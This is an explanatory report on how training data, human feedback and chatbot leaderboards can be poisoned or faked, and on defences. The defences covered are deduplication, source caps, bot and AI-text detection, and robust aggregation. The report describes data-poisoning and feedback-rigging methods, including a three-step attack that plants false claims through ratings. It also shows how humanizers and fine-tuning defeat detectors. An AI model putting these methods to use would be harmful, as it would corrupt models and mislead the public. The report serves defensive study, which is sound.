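The two percentages are compatible because NewsGuard asked only about false stories that the network had spread, where failures were most likely, while the later study also asked more general questions. The argument about references is weaker than it looks because a model can absorb a claim without naming the site it came from. In the bushfire experiment, false posts changed what a model wrote about the fires, and no citation would have revealed this. Still, a link to a Pravda page is better evidence that the model found the page through a search than that it was trained on it.

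Manipulators can also exploit data voids. Reliable outlets don't cover an invented event until someone debunks it, so anyone who invents a story creates a void and fills it at the same time. Lawfare describes how false narratives saturate fringe sites until AI systems pick them up. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, October 2025), an investigation into chatbots that surface Russian state media, cites earlier research suggesting that hostile states target such voids.

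Fact-checks can also fill these gaps. In an informal test in November 2025, a writer at the University of Technology Sydney tried two of NewsGuard's prompts, including one about the claim that Ukraine's president had banned the social network Truth Social. ChatGPT and Copilot called both stories false and linked to fact-checkers.

These tests suggest that chatbots sometimes find the network's pages when little else is available. They don't show that the network has changed what any model learned in training. To test that, researchers would need to turn off web search and compare models trained with and without the network's pages. Outsiders can turn off search in some systems, but only someone who controls the training data can run the comparison.

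### What developers can remove, and what they lose

The most common defence is to remove near-duplicates:

1. A program splits each document into overlapping runs of, say, five words.
2. It compares two documents by dividing the number of runs they share by the number of different runs that appear in either. If each has 100 runs and they share 90, the result is 90/110, or 0.82.
3. If the result is above a chosen threshold, such as 0.8, the program treats the documents as copies and keeps only one.

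Removing duplicate documents should work well against a network that mostly republishes other people's articles. It works badly against comments, because the same 40 words can appear on thousands of otherwise unrelated pages. When Graf and colleagues added a filter for duplicate documents, just as many planted comments survived. Comparing passages instead of whole pages would catch identical comments, but not reworded ones. In their tests, having a language model rewrite the training text removed gibberish triggers but preserved about two-thirds of the planted claims about brands.

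Removing copies also removes evidence of genuine popularity. If 300 newspapers print the same agency report and the filter keeps one copy, the training text no longer shows that 300 editors thought it worth printing.

A developer can also weight text by its source, for example by drawing documents from reliable sites more often. If forum posts have a tenth of the usual weight, 1,000 planted posts influence training about as much as 100 would at full weight. But this also reduces the influence of people who know something that no established outlet reports, such as owners of an unusual machine. False claims can still reach trusted sites. EUvsDisinfo, an EU project that tracks Russian disinformation, notes that Wikipedia has quoted sources in the Pravda network.

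A developer can cap how much any one site contributes to training data without having to judge which sites are reliable. The Pravda network published over 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy. A cap of 1,000 documents per site would leave at most 150,000 from its 150 sites. If the developer knew that one operator ran all the sites and applied the cap to the operator, only 1,000 would remain. Otherwise the operator can get around the cap by opening more sites. The same cap would allow Reddit, where millions of people write, no more documents than a personal blog. It would also miss an actor who left one comment on each of 100,000 sites.

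Better caps and weights depend on provenance, a record kept with each passage of where and when it appeared, which account posted it, and whether it was part of the article or a comment. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from articles, giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page over time to find text added later. They haven't tested how well these measures work. Keeping account names creates a privacy risk and doesn't show which accounts are fake.

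Records of where training text came from are most useful after someone exposes a campaign, because the developer can then find the campaign's text and leave it out of the next model's training data. Repairing the current model is harder. When Tian and Rizoiu retrained models on the true capitals, the models gave correct answers again, but the decisions that depended on them did not fully recover.

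All these defences do more harm when the model needs to learn how many people share a view or experience. Suppose 500 people separately complain that a phone's new software drains the battery, and a competitor plants 500 complaints about another phone. A filter strict enough to reduce the planted complaints to one would probably do the same to the honest ones. The model would still learn that people have made both complaints, but not that 500 customers made the first one.

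## How can the feedback used to train models be faked or captured?

Ratings are easier to protect than training text because a developer can usually decide whose ratings to use, while anyone can post on the web. But developers collect far fewer ratings than web pages, so each false rating has more effect.

Feedback comes from four sources. Contract annotators rate and correct answers for a particular company, often through an agency. Crowd workers take short paid tasks on sites such as Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk. Ordinary users press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button in a chatbot. Some developers also have another language model rate answers.

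Bad ratings do the most damage when they all favor the same answer, because they can then reverse the overall preference instead of only weakening it. Suppose 70 of 100 honest raters prefer answer A to answer B. If 50 careless raters then click at random, A's share falls to about 63% and A still wins. If one actor instead adds 50 votes for B, A's share falls to about 47% and B wins.

### Careless, borrowed and hostile ratings

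OpenAI's projects can include more than ten thousand contractors, according to an internal document cited in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026). Some contractors read real users' ChatGPT conversations (Cox, *Inside 'Project Lily'*, 2026). The rules forbid contractors to use AI for the work, but two of the three Cox interviewed about these projects said people had lost their jobs for doing so. Reviewers look for repetitive words, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously fast work. They are not allowed to use AI detectors, which the document describes as unreliable.

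Between March 2023 and April 2024, contractors at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, flooded a programme for training Google's systems with gibberish, false information and text written by GPT models. Futurism, citing documents obtained by the magazine Inc., reports that many of them were still paid. TechRepublic's *Scale AI Leaks Meta, Google, xAI Confidential Files* describes company spreadsheets that labelled some contractors as "cheating" and listed others as "mistakenly banned".

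Another contractor, who had worked on models for several companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or picking the worst one to sabotage the training. The contractor wasn't sure this made much difference, because hundreds of other people were also rating. That doubt is reasonable for one person acting alone, since a single saboteur among the 100 raters in the example would lower A's share by about 0.7 percentage points.

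Crowd workers are harder to supervise because they may never work for the same client twice. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), a study of how people and models interpret the word "they", had to discard the work of 23 of its 41 crowd workers. It still had to pay all 41, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33.

Many crowd workers also use chatbots. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 155 researchers, 100 of whom had collected written answers from crowd workers. Forty-four of those 100 had noticed answers written by language models. The true share is probably higher, since the most experienced researchers reported such answers more often. The paper also cites an estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers relied on language models to produce text, and a study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them to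 answer open-ended questions. Nine of the 155 researchers said they had used generative AI to fill in parts of the survey.

These figures are for written answers. A worker who only has to click on the better of two replies saves less time by asking a chatbot, and can cheat more easily by clicking without reading the replies. Chatbot use is a greater risk in feedback tasks that ask for a written critique.

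Raters who copy a chatbot's judgement don't need to share an aim for their ratings to have a common source. If 30 of 100 raters ask the same chatbot which answer is better and submit its choice, and it always picks the same one, its judgement is counted 30 times and the 100 ratings contain at most 71 independent judgements.

A developer who replaces all the raters with one model takes this further, because the ratings will all share that model's mistakes, as Bara's repeated readings of a single memo did. The choice is understandable. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), language models labelling texts from published studies agreed with the human coders more than 165 crowd workers did.

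Pressure can also make model raters change their choices. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 15 models choose the better of two answers, then calmly told them they had chosen the other one. Nine models almost never accepted this, while the other six accepted it in 4% to 33% of trials. Open pressure worked far better, with a median success rate of 91% across the 13 models that had a clean test. Ordinary rating tasks don't involve such pressure, but an answer under review could contain it.

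### Inconsistency is not fraud

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) show in *Position* that honest raters routinely give the same answer very different scores, which can make them look like cheats. In PRISM, the dataset of chatbot ratings they examined, one person scored the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100. Another scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 one time and 54 another. Raters must enter a number even when they have no real opinion about a reply, and some replies look balanced or evasive depending on what the rater has in mind.

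Inconsistency was widespread among raters. When Ghafouri and colleagues compared each person's scores for very similar items, the typical PRISM rater's scores differed by at least 15 points on 56% of the pairs. Raters who passed attention checks were also inconsistent, and age, education and politics barely predicted inconsistency.

Consistent ratings don't prove that a rater is honest. A program that always gives one company's answers top marks would pass any test that repeats a question to check for consistency, while many honest raters would fail.

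Filtering out inconsistent raters can change the result. Ghafouri and colleagues tested this on a dataset from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which the same 100 Prolific participants rated how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were. They repeatedly drew five raters for each request and recorded whether most scored it above 50. They report that filtering out the inconsistent raters flipped the majority label for 18.6% of the requests.

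That figure seems too high. According to the paper's appendix, using only the more consistent half of the raters flipped 17 requests, and using the less consistent half flipped 11. Seventeen out of 150 is 11.3%, and the headline figure roughly matches the two counts added together. The dataset also makes flips likely, because its designers chose nearly two-thirds of the requests from the middle of the harm scale, where opinion is most divided.

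Filtering out the less consistent raters also made the group stricter, because the more consistent raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average. It is unclear whether the group also became more accurate, partly because of how the paper measured inconsistency. It compared how much a person's scores varied within a topic with how much they varied across randomly chosen requests. A careful reader who gave a dangerous question about self-harm a high score and a harmless one a low score could therefore look inconsistent. The paper leaves open whether filtering would improve a reward model.

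Asking raters to explain their choices is a weak check on whether their ratings are genuine, because even real people acting in good faith can fluently justify choices they didn't make. In another of Wu's experiments, 50 people compared pairs of AI answers and then justified their choices. Four times each, they were shown the answer they had rejected and told it was the one they had picked. They failed to notice 91% of these swaps, and some praised details found only in the answer they had rejected.

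### How much bad feedback does it take?

Wu also trained reward models on data with a known share of the preferences reversed at random. Wu measured the damage by the margin, the average gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected answers. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the margin of a model with 86 million parameters, and reversing 33% halved that of a model with 2 billion.

Noisy labels can shrink the margin between two answers without changing which one ranks higher. If a third of raters click at random, on average this has the same effect as reversing a sixth of the labels. In the example with answers A and B, the 50 random clickers cut A's lead in score from 0.85 to 0.55, but A stayed ahead. This helps explain why the usual measure of a reward model, how often it ranks pairs correctly, fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of labels were reversed.

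The effect depended heavily on which labels were reversed. When Wu reversed the labels on the 30% of pairs that were the closest calls, the smaller model changed its preference on 40% of pairs, compared with 23% when the clearest pairs were reversed. An actor with a limited number of false ratings would do best to use them where honest raters are almost evenly split, which is also where a false rating is hardest to notice.

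A reward model's scores don't show whether its training labels were corrupted. Wu had reward models pick the best of up to 64 answers to each of 200 questions. A model trained with half its labels reversed, which makes them pure noise, picked no better than chance, but the score it gave its chosen answer kept rising as the number of answers grew.

Random errors are a poor model of someone who wants to plant a particular claim. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied that case and found that a user with no special access could change a model's factual claims through ratings alone. Such a user can't write the training examples, because the model writes the answers. The attack works around this in three steps:

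1. The user words a request so that the model is about equally likely to give a true answer or a chosen false one.
2. The user rates the false answer up and the true one down.
3. The developer later trains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's, and the preference for the false answer carries over to ordinary questions.

The main tests used Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model, with some checks on Qwen 2.5-7B. The researchers simulated the feedback, mixing 200 planted ratings with 1,800 ordinary ones, so 10% were planted. One aim was to make the model treat invented entities, such as an animal called a wag, as real.

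The researchers first let the attacker place false question-and-answer pairs directly in the training data. The model then chose the false claim in 97% of multiple-choice questions and stated it in 93% of open-ended answers. These figures are an upper limit on what an attacker could achieve through ratings. An ordinary user, who can only write requests and rate the replies, raised the rate at which the model chose the false claim in multiple-choice questions about invented entities from 5% to between 51% and 65%, depending on how the requests were worded.

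The ordinary user had much less success when the model had to answer in its own words. With up to 2,000 planted ratings among 5,000, the model still gave its usual answers about invented entities and false financial news. When 5,000 of 10,000 ratings were planted, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure computer code was an exception, appearing in 60% of open-ended solutions after only 200 planted ratings. Hillel and colleagues suggest that ratings can more easily shift a model between things it can already do than teach it something new. If so, false ratings would more easily make a model favour one of two familiar brands than make it present a nonexistent brand as real.

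The effect also depended on the training method. The results above come from a method that learns from separate thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. With a method that learns from pairs of answers, the effect was only about 11% on multiple-choice questions and 5% on open-ended ones. The paper calls the two methods' results comparable, which these numbers hardly support.

Adding honest feedback gave little protection. When 100 planted ratings about financial news were mixed with 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false headline 73% of the time, compared with 34% before any ratings were planted. Honest ratings about other subjects don't contradict the false ones. Similarly, clean training text did not dilute the hidden triggers that Souly and colleagues planted.

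It is much less clear whether the attack would work on a provider that filters its feedback. Hillel and colleagues could not test commercial safeguards, and every planted rating in their experiments reached the training data. Planted conversations would look odd, because the user has to supply the false answer before praising it. A provider could discard ratings from such conversations, limit how many ratings it uses from one account, or have contractors check ratings. An account limit would stop a single persistent user but not someone with hundreds of accounts. The experiments give a good reason not to train on unfiltered ratings, but they don't show that one person could change what ChatGPT says about the world.

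### Votes on public leaderboards

Votes also determine which models look best to the public. On LMArena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a visitor types a question, reads replies from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the same formula developers use for reward models. A high rank can bring a company users and funding, which gives people a reason to fake votes even if nobody trains models on them.

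In January 2025, Huang, Nasr and colleagues estimated in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* that moving a high-ranked model up or down one place would take fewer than 1,000 votes. Raising the lowest-ranked model they considered by four places took 381 votes, while raising the fifth-placed model by four places took 3,127. Lower-ranked models usually have fewer votes, so each new vote changes their scores more.

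A model's rank depends on its rivals' scores, so a manipulator can help it by voting against a close rival, even in comparisons where the model doesn't appear. *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on about 1.7 million past votes for 129 models and found that hundreds of new votes could improve a model's rank.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) added two more methods, neither of which needs dishonest votes. They tested both on a public LMArena dataset of just over 100,000 votes on 55 models, adding at most 10,000 votes or ten copies of a model.

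| Method | What the manipulator does | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest voting | Votes for the target, or for weak models against its rivals | 20 places |
| Choosing questions | Asks only about things the target does well | 15 places |
| Adding models | Enters copies of a model that loses to the target but beats its rivals | 15 places |
| Choosing questions and adding models | Combines the two | 45 places |

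The choice of questions can distort a ranking even if every vote is an honest opinion about the two replies on the screen. Questions in Hungarian, for instance, lifted one model from 33rd place to 18th. A search for dishonest voters would not detect this kind of distortion.

Larger leaderboards are harder to manipulate, but only in proportion to their number of votes. In this dataset, fewer than 2,000 dishonest votes were enough to raise a model two or three places. LMArena's text leaderboard has more than 5 million votes, so the same proportion would be about 100,000. That is far more than the hundreds that Min and colleagues needed, partly because the number needed depends on how close the models' scores are. A model just below several others with nearly equal scores can pass them all with a small gain.

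Defences are less developed than the attacks. Fleisig and colleagues mention two defences that LMArena uses, bot detection and a filter on replies that reveal a model's name, citing the January 2025 paper for both. The filter doesn't keep the models anonymous, since the researchers identified open-weight models with a precision above 80% by checking which one would have been most likely to write a given reply. They knew of no protection against chosen questions or added models.

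They suggest requiring verified accounts, looking for voters whose choices always help one model, and stopping people from skipping through comparisons until the target model appears. They also propose giving each group of similar questions equal weight and switching to a scoring formula that resists dishonest raters. None of the three teams' estimates comes from an attack on the live site, where a sudden run of votes might attract attention.

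### What a rating is for

The harm a fake rating does depends on what the developer uses the rating for. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely make this clear. Raters may extend the developer's own judgement to new cases, supply evidence, or exercise authority over how a system behaves. The evidence can concern facts or people's preferences, and fake ratings affect the two differently.

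OpenAI's InstructGPT project in 2022 used raters to extend the developer's judgement. Its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and they tended to reject candidate raters who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. A false rating in such a project misrepresents the researchers' own preferences, so they can correct it by rating the answer themselves.

When ratings sample people's tastes, as with two birthday poems, there is no correct answer and honest raters will disagree. Coyne therefore advises against checking these ratings by how well raters agree with one another or with the developer. Fake ratings distort the result directly, as the studio's fake fans did for the film.

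When ratings are evidence about a fact, such as the right dose of a medicine, a pharmacist can overrule false ones, however many there are. Developers can also reasonably exclude raters who know nothing about medicine, but they couldn't reasonably exclude people for lack of expertise if the ratings were meant to measure people's tastes.

Some questions have no correct answer but still need a decision, such as how freely a chatbot should discuss a divisive political issue. If raters have authority over that decision, their ratings count because of who they are. Coyne thinks they could gain this authority if they were a random or representative group and the developer agreed to give it to them. A fake rating would then take away part of a decision they were entitled to make. This would wrong them even if the result stayed the same, as a stuffed ballot wrongs voters even when it doesn't change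 who wins. Users who happen to click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button don't have this authority, because nobody chose them to represent anyone.

The same distinction applies to filtering honest raters. Dropping the inconsistent half of the PluriHarms participants might be sensible if their scores were evidence of how dangerous a request is. But if the participants were there to decide what an AI system may answer, dropping them would deny a say to the more lenient half.

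Coyne also warns that a company can appear to hand responsibility to its raters while keeping most of the control. Captured feedback creates a related problem, because a company could sincerely tell the public that its users had chosen a policy when most of the ratings behind it came from one person's accounts.

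## Can fake voices be identified from what they write and do?

If a company could tell which ratings came from one person's accounts, it could discard them and count the rest. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) distinguishes three kinds of evidence that detectors use to find fake voices. Text detectors examine the wording of a post, account detectors examine a profile and its history, and coordination detectors look for accounts that behave too much alike.

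None of these directly measures how many independent people are behind a set of posts. A real customer may use a chatbot to tidy up a review, and a paid promoter may write one by hand.

### Text written by a program

Language models tend to produce likely words, so many AI-text detectors measure how predictable a passage is to another language model. Others are trained on labelled examples of human and AI writing.

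The best commercial detectors are now very accurate on unaltered documents. In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (2026), the detector Pangram 4.1 caught 96.7% of documents written entirely by AI and wrongly flagged almost no human ones. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) reports that Pangram 4 flagged only two of 20,100 web pages assumed to be free of AI writing. Pangram 4 caught about 71% of AI texts in languages other than English, while an open detector caught 36%.

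Rewriting AI text makes it harder to detect, but how much harder depends on the method. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) set nine freely available detectors to wrongly flag 1% of unaltered human documents. The best detector, Binoculars, caught 74% of AI documents. It caught 68% after a program paraphrased them, but only 30% after a program replaced about a fifth of the words with synonyms.

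Commercial "humanizers", which rewrite AI text to evade detection, can be more effective. *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026) found that detectors caught fewer than 4% of AI-rewritten research abstracts after a humanizer had processed them. The study also tested abstracts from 2013–2015, before chatbots were common, after a language model had lightly edited them. Pangram flagged 64% of these, and GPTZero, another commercial detector, flagged 38%. Although a language model had edited these abstracts, anyone counting opinions would want to include an author who only had help with grammar.

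Researchers often compare detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen fake higher than a randomly chosen genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. In *Humanized but Still True?* (2026), only one of five detectors exceeded an AUC of 0.8 when separating human text from AI-styled rewrites.

AI-written social media posts are even harder to detect because they are short and informal. In *When Detection Fails*, Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025) took the position of someone planning an astroturfing campaign and generated 505,159 posts on 11 controversial topics. They used both ordinary models and models they had trained further on up to 2,000 real tweets. The extra training cost between three cents and $26 per model.

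| Who or what judged the posts | Accuracy on posts from ordinary GPT-4o | Accuracy after training GPT-4o on tweets |
|---|---|---|
| A detector trained on posts from the same model | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero, as sold | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| People | 61% | 54% |

Half the posts in the detector tests were human, so GPTZero's 49.4% accuracy is no better than guessing. A defender would rarely have the advantage that the detector in the top row had, because an operator has no reason to share a private model. Repeated paraphrasing was a poor disguise by comparison. The specially trained detector was 90% accurate after GPT-4o had paraphrased real tweets once, and 94% accurate after three rounds.

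These detectors date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, but a short post still gives a detector little evidence. Many comments recommending a knife are under 50 words. When Shill and Nandi cut documents to that length, the share of AI texts caught by one detector, Fast-DetectGPT, fell from 72% to 32%. Another, RADAR, wrongly flagged 61% of the human texts as AI.

### Accounts that behave like programs

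Account detectors rely on signals that are harder to fake quickly, such as an account's age, its followers and how often it posts. Some also examine the order of an account's actions. *TRACE-Bot* (2026) measures how well a record of those actions compresses, since a repetitive sequence such as "post, repost, post, repost" shrinks more than a person's irregular one.

*Account-History Features for Social Bot Detection* (Katyal, 2026) compared detectors on 2,432 Twitter accounts that people had labelled as human or bot. A detector using only profiles and account histories had an AUC of 0.977, compared with 0.830 for one using only text. In a separate test, rewriting the bots' tweets to resemble human ones lowered the text detector's AUC from 0.842 to 0.785 and hardly affected the other detector.

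The dataset probably makes account history look more useful than it is. Twitter had verified 46% of the human accounts and 1% of the bots, so many of the humans were probably well-known people or organisations. Bots are easier to distinguish from accounts like these than from honest newcomers with few followers. *Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* makes a related criticism of bot datasets and recommends testing detectors on honest people who post as often as bots do.

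Katyal acknowledges that the method would miss stolen accounts and bots that had built a convincing history. Checking account age wouldn't have exposed the accounts in Vijeh's study that kept naming one knife brand, since their histories went back about four and a half years.

Detectors can become much less accurate when bots adapt. In *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots*, La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues (2026) analysed a five-day experiment on a purpose-built social network with 80 bots and 225 recruited participants. The bots had learned by trial and error to spread opinions while avoiding a detector. Detectors trained on standard datasets, along with language models asked to spot bots, classified between 39% and 56% of accounts correctly, compared with the 51% that would have come from calling every account a bot.

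When participants' reports were weighted by how good each person was at spotting bots, they correctly classified 65% of accounts. An account that four people reported had an 86% chance of being a bot, but nobody reported 38 of the 80 bots. When the researchers retrained the detectors on accounts from the experiment and combined them with the participants' reports, accuracy reached about 80%. A platform could do this only after someone had correctly labelled part of the campaign.

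Detectors that analyze who follows whom also do worse against newer bots. In *Beyond Individual Mimicry* (2026), their F1 scores were 60–70% on a network of accounts run by language models, compared with 85–95% on older datasets. F1 combines the share of bots a detector finds with the share of its flags that are correct.

### Accounts that act together

Coordination detectors are the best suited to synthetic consensus, because an operator's accounts must all push the same message. They are hard to test, since researchers seldom know for certain which real accounts are working together. In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) solved this by adding their own campaigns to real posts from 195 Telegram channels, mostly about international conflicts. A language model wrote the posts for five to 20 fake channels. Each channel published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, plus one or four promoting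 an invented story.

| What the detector looks for | Campaign it catches | AUC | What defeats or weakens it | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical text within an hour | Channels copy one post | 1.00 | Each channel rewords the post | 0.36–0.53 |
| Posts at the same moments | Channels post within five minutes | 0.95–0.97 | Posts are spread over six hours | 0.42–0.54 |
| The same link within an hour | Posts share a link | 1.00 | Posts have no link | No useful signal |
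| Similar meaning within six hours | Four campaign posts a day | 1.00 | One post a day with a vague claim | 0.87–0.94 |

An operator with a language model can defeat the first three detectors at almost no cost. Comparing meaning works much better, even when half the channels write in Russian and half in English. But despite an AUC of 0.87–0.94, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels in the slow campaigns would have found at most one fake channel on average. Honest channels that cover the same events also resemble one another.

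The detector also wrongly flagged some groups of real channels far more often than others. To catch 80% of the fake channels in the hardest campaign, it had to flag about 17% of the real ones. It flagged 30% of real channels devoted to alternative geopolitics and 27% of those aligned with Iran, but only 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. These rates are rough because some groups were small. For example, there were only eight Israeli channels.

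### Why most flagged accounts can be real

Even a good detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags if fake accounts are rare. Suppose 2% of 10,000 accounts are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fakes while wrongly flagging 5% of real accounts. It flags 190 of the 200 fake accounts and 490 of the 9,800 real ones, so only about 28% of the 680 flagged accounts are fake. The detector could wrongly flag only about 0.2% of real accounts if 90% of its flags were to be correct.

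A second detector with the same error rates would help a great deal if its mistakes were unrelated to the first one's. About 88% of the accounts flagged by both would then be fake. But both detectors may flag an account for the same reason, such as being new and having few followers, so their agreement can be weaker evidence than it seems, just like agreement between people.

The likelihood that a flag is correct depends as much on the share of fakes as on the detector. Five of the shopper's twelve comments about knives were planted, and at that rate about 93% of the same detector's flags would be correct. Someone reading the comments wouldn't know what share of them was fake.

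The harm from false flags depends on how people use them. If a platform bans every flagged account, 490 real people lose their accounts. If an AI system leaves those accounts out of a count instead, the fake share of the count falls from 2% to about 0.1%. The count is also fair to real users as a group, provided the 490 hold the same mix of opinions as other real users.

Detection errors may not fall evenly on both sides of a question, as the Telegram experiment showed. Suppose 10,000 real people are evenly split, and a detector wrongly flags 2% of supporters and 30% of opponents. Removing the flagged accounts leaves 4,900 supporters and 3,500 opponents, which makes support appear to be 58% rather than 50%.

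### Copies and witnesses can produce the same reports

Better detectors would make fewer of these mistakes, but any rule that uses only the reports will make some. Bara's example of two agreeing reporters, each right 70% of the time, proves this when applied to a claim that starts at even odds. If one reporter copied the other, the claim is 70% likely to be true. If they investigated separately, both say "true" with probability 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 when the claim is true and 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 when it is false, so the claim is 0.49/(0.49 + 0.09), or 84.5%, likely to be true. The reports look the same in both cases, so the rule must give the same answer for both and be wrong in at least one.

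The safest single answer is about 77.2%, halfway between the two, which is wrong by 7.2 percentage points in either situation. Choosing an answer at random doesn't reduce the worst average error. With five favourable reports, the correct probabilities are 70% for copies and 98.6% for independent witnesses, so the unavoidable error rises to about 14 points.

A rule can still be right on average if it accounts for how common copying is. If the second reporter copies the first in half of all pairs, the correct probability after two favourable reports is 75.3%. That is too high for the copied pairs and too low for the independent ones, but correct for all pairs together. It stops being correct if someone starts planting copies, which is the situation a detector is meant to handle.

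The wording of real reports might also reveal their origin. Bara tested this with four reports on the revenue of each of 200 fictional companies. The four reports came either from one memo or from four separate memos. Bara then replaced the explanations in the reports with standard text, using either similar or different vocabulary, and left the revenue estimates unchanged. A program grouped reports with similar explanations and treated each group as one source.

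The program responded to wording and hardly at all to where the information came from. Changing the vocabulary changed the average number of groups by 1.425. Changing the true number of memos from one to four changed it by only 0.040, which could easily be chance. Making the program stricter or more lenient didn't help. At every setting, it either merged at least 84.6% of the similarly worded pairs from different memos or separated at least 84.6% of the differently worded pairs from the same memo.

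This test was deliberately hard. The standard explanations contained nothing specific to any memo, so the program had almost no chance of finding the true sources. The experiment shows that wording can completely mislead such a program, but it doesn't measure how often this would happen with ordinary posts.

Knowing which readings shared a source made the estimates much more reliable in Bara's experiment with repeated readings of one memo. When 32 readings were treated as independent, only 26% of the 95% intervals contained the true revenue. Accounting for the shared memo kept that share between 85% and 94%, regardless of the number of readings. Also accounting for the language model's repeated misreadings kept it between 94% and 95.3%. But records of sources help only if they are accurate, and an actor who wants to look like several people has a strong incentive to falsify them.

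### Tracing copies in the news

News articles contain more clues about their origin than Bara's standard explanations do. Metales and colleagues searched 200,000 English articles from 2017–2019 for shared runs of five words, much as developers do when they remove duplicates from training data. They linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy from another outlet. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the collection, so many articles' near-copies were missing.

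The researchers checked 150 of the matched pairs and judged that 123 shared a source, most often a news agency or a common owner. The other 27 matched because of standard text such as login pages. The method also caught 92% of articles that the researchers edited the way a newspaper edits agency copy, removing the credit and opening line and cutting the end. But when three language models each rewrote 200 articles, the method caught none of the 600 rewrites.

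Metales and colleagues therefore tried comparing facts rather than phrasing. A rewrite usually keeps the original's names, dates and figures, while a reporter who covers the event separately tends to add new ones, such as another witness's name. Their test measures the share of the later article's details, including quotations, that are missing from the earlier one, and treats the later article as a copy if that share is below 40%.

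The test caught between 81% and 91% of the rewrites, depending on which language model wrote them, and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. Its AUC for separating rewrites from independent reports was 0.98–0.99. When the rewriting model also invented a few details, the test caught 74%. It caught only 17% of pairs in which journalists had reworked the same agency story or press release, because journalists usually add material of their own.

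The test would also work badly on forum comments. If two cooks independently name the same knife brand and give no other specifics, the second comment contains no new names, so the test would treat it as a copy of the first.

The researchers then tested whether removing copies would protect a language model acting as a judge. They inserted true and false claims into 15,084 real articles and grouped the articles that their detectors linked as copies. The judge saw either every report of a claim or only the earliest from each group. The table shows the share of claims each judge accepted.

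| Claims | phi4, all reports | phi4, one per group | Llama 3.2, all reports | Llama 3.2, one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, spread by reprints | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, spread by AI rewrites | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
| False, spread by rewrites with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding sources | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

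The gain for rewrites is large and comes entirely from comparing names and figures, since matching phrases linked none of the rewrites. The result for reprints is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used the phrase-matching detector to find those groups of articles. Llama 3.2 also accepted fewer true claims, because some of the repetition that had led it to accept them was gone.

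Removing copies did not help when two sources had agreed on a lie and written separate articles. An operator can create a synthetic consensus the same way, by giving each persona its own story about a product instead of rewording one post.

A system also can't safely replace the judge with a rule that accepts any claim found in two separate groups. That rule accepted 99% of the lies from colluding sources but only half of the true claims, because many true stories have a single source. An actor can also improve the odds of beating the rule by posting more copies. If a detector catches 92% of copies and misses the rest independently, an actor who posts ten copies has a 57% chance that at least one will pass as a second source. In practice, misses among AI rewrites tended to cluster in a few articles, so the risk from AI rewrites was lower.

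### What detection is still good for

Detection works well against operators who take few precautions, such as those who post the same sentence from many accounts at once. It also makes careful campaigns more expensive. The Telegram campaigns became hard to find only when each channel carried one campaign post a day instead of four, so an operator would need four times as many channels to post as much. Checks on account history push operators towards buying old accounts, but the Israeli firm IntelEye found that purchased accounts often don't work.

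The platform has most of these advantages, because it can see when people opened their accounts and everything they have posted. A chatbot that retrieves twelve comments may have only their text, which is the evidence an operator of fake accounts can change most easily. The operator can also run drafts through a public detector and post only those that pass. Looking for fake accounts also won't catch an error that honest people all repeat from one mistaken article.

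An AI system therefore also needs ways to limit the damage from fake voices it fails to identify. Taking the median of a set of ratings, for example, keeps a few extreme ones from moving the result far, whether they come from fake accounts or from real people with unusual tastes. But such a rule still counts accounts, so it protects the result only while one actor controls a limited share of them.

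## Which ways of combining scores limit the pull of fake accounts?

The rule for combining scores determines what share of fake accounts a result can withstand. Some rules fail with one fake account, while others hold until fake accounts outnumber honest ones. No useful rule holds if one actor can open unlimited free accounts that the rule treats like everyone else's.

### Mean, trimmed mean and median

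Suppose nine owners honestly report how many hours a laptop's battery lasts, and their answers are 8, 9, 9, 10, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 12. The maker then adds fake reports of 100 hours. The mean is the ordinary average. The trimmed mean used here drops the lowest 20% and the highest 20% of reports, each rounded down to a whole number of reports, and averages the rest. The median is the middle report, or the average of the middle two.

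| Fake reports added | Mean | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 19 | 10.2 | 10 |
| 3 | 32.5 | 21.6 | 10.5 |
| 8 | 52.4 | 51.3 | 12 |
| 10 | 57.4 | 58.8 | 100 |

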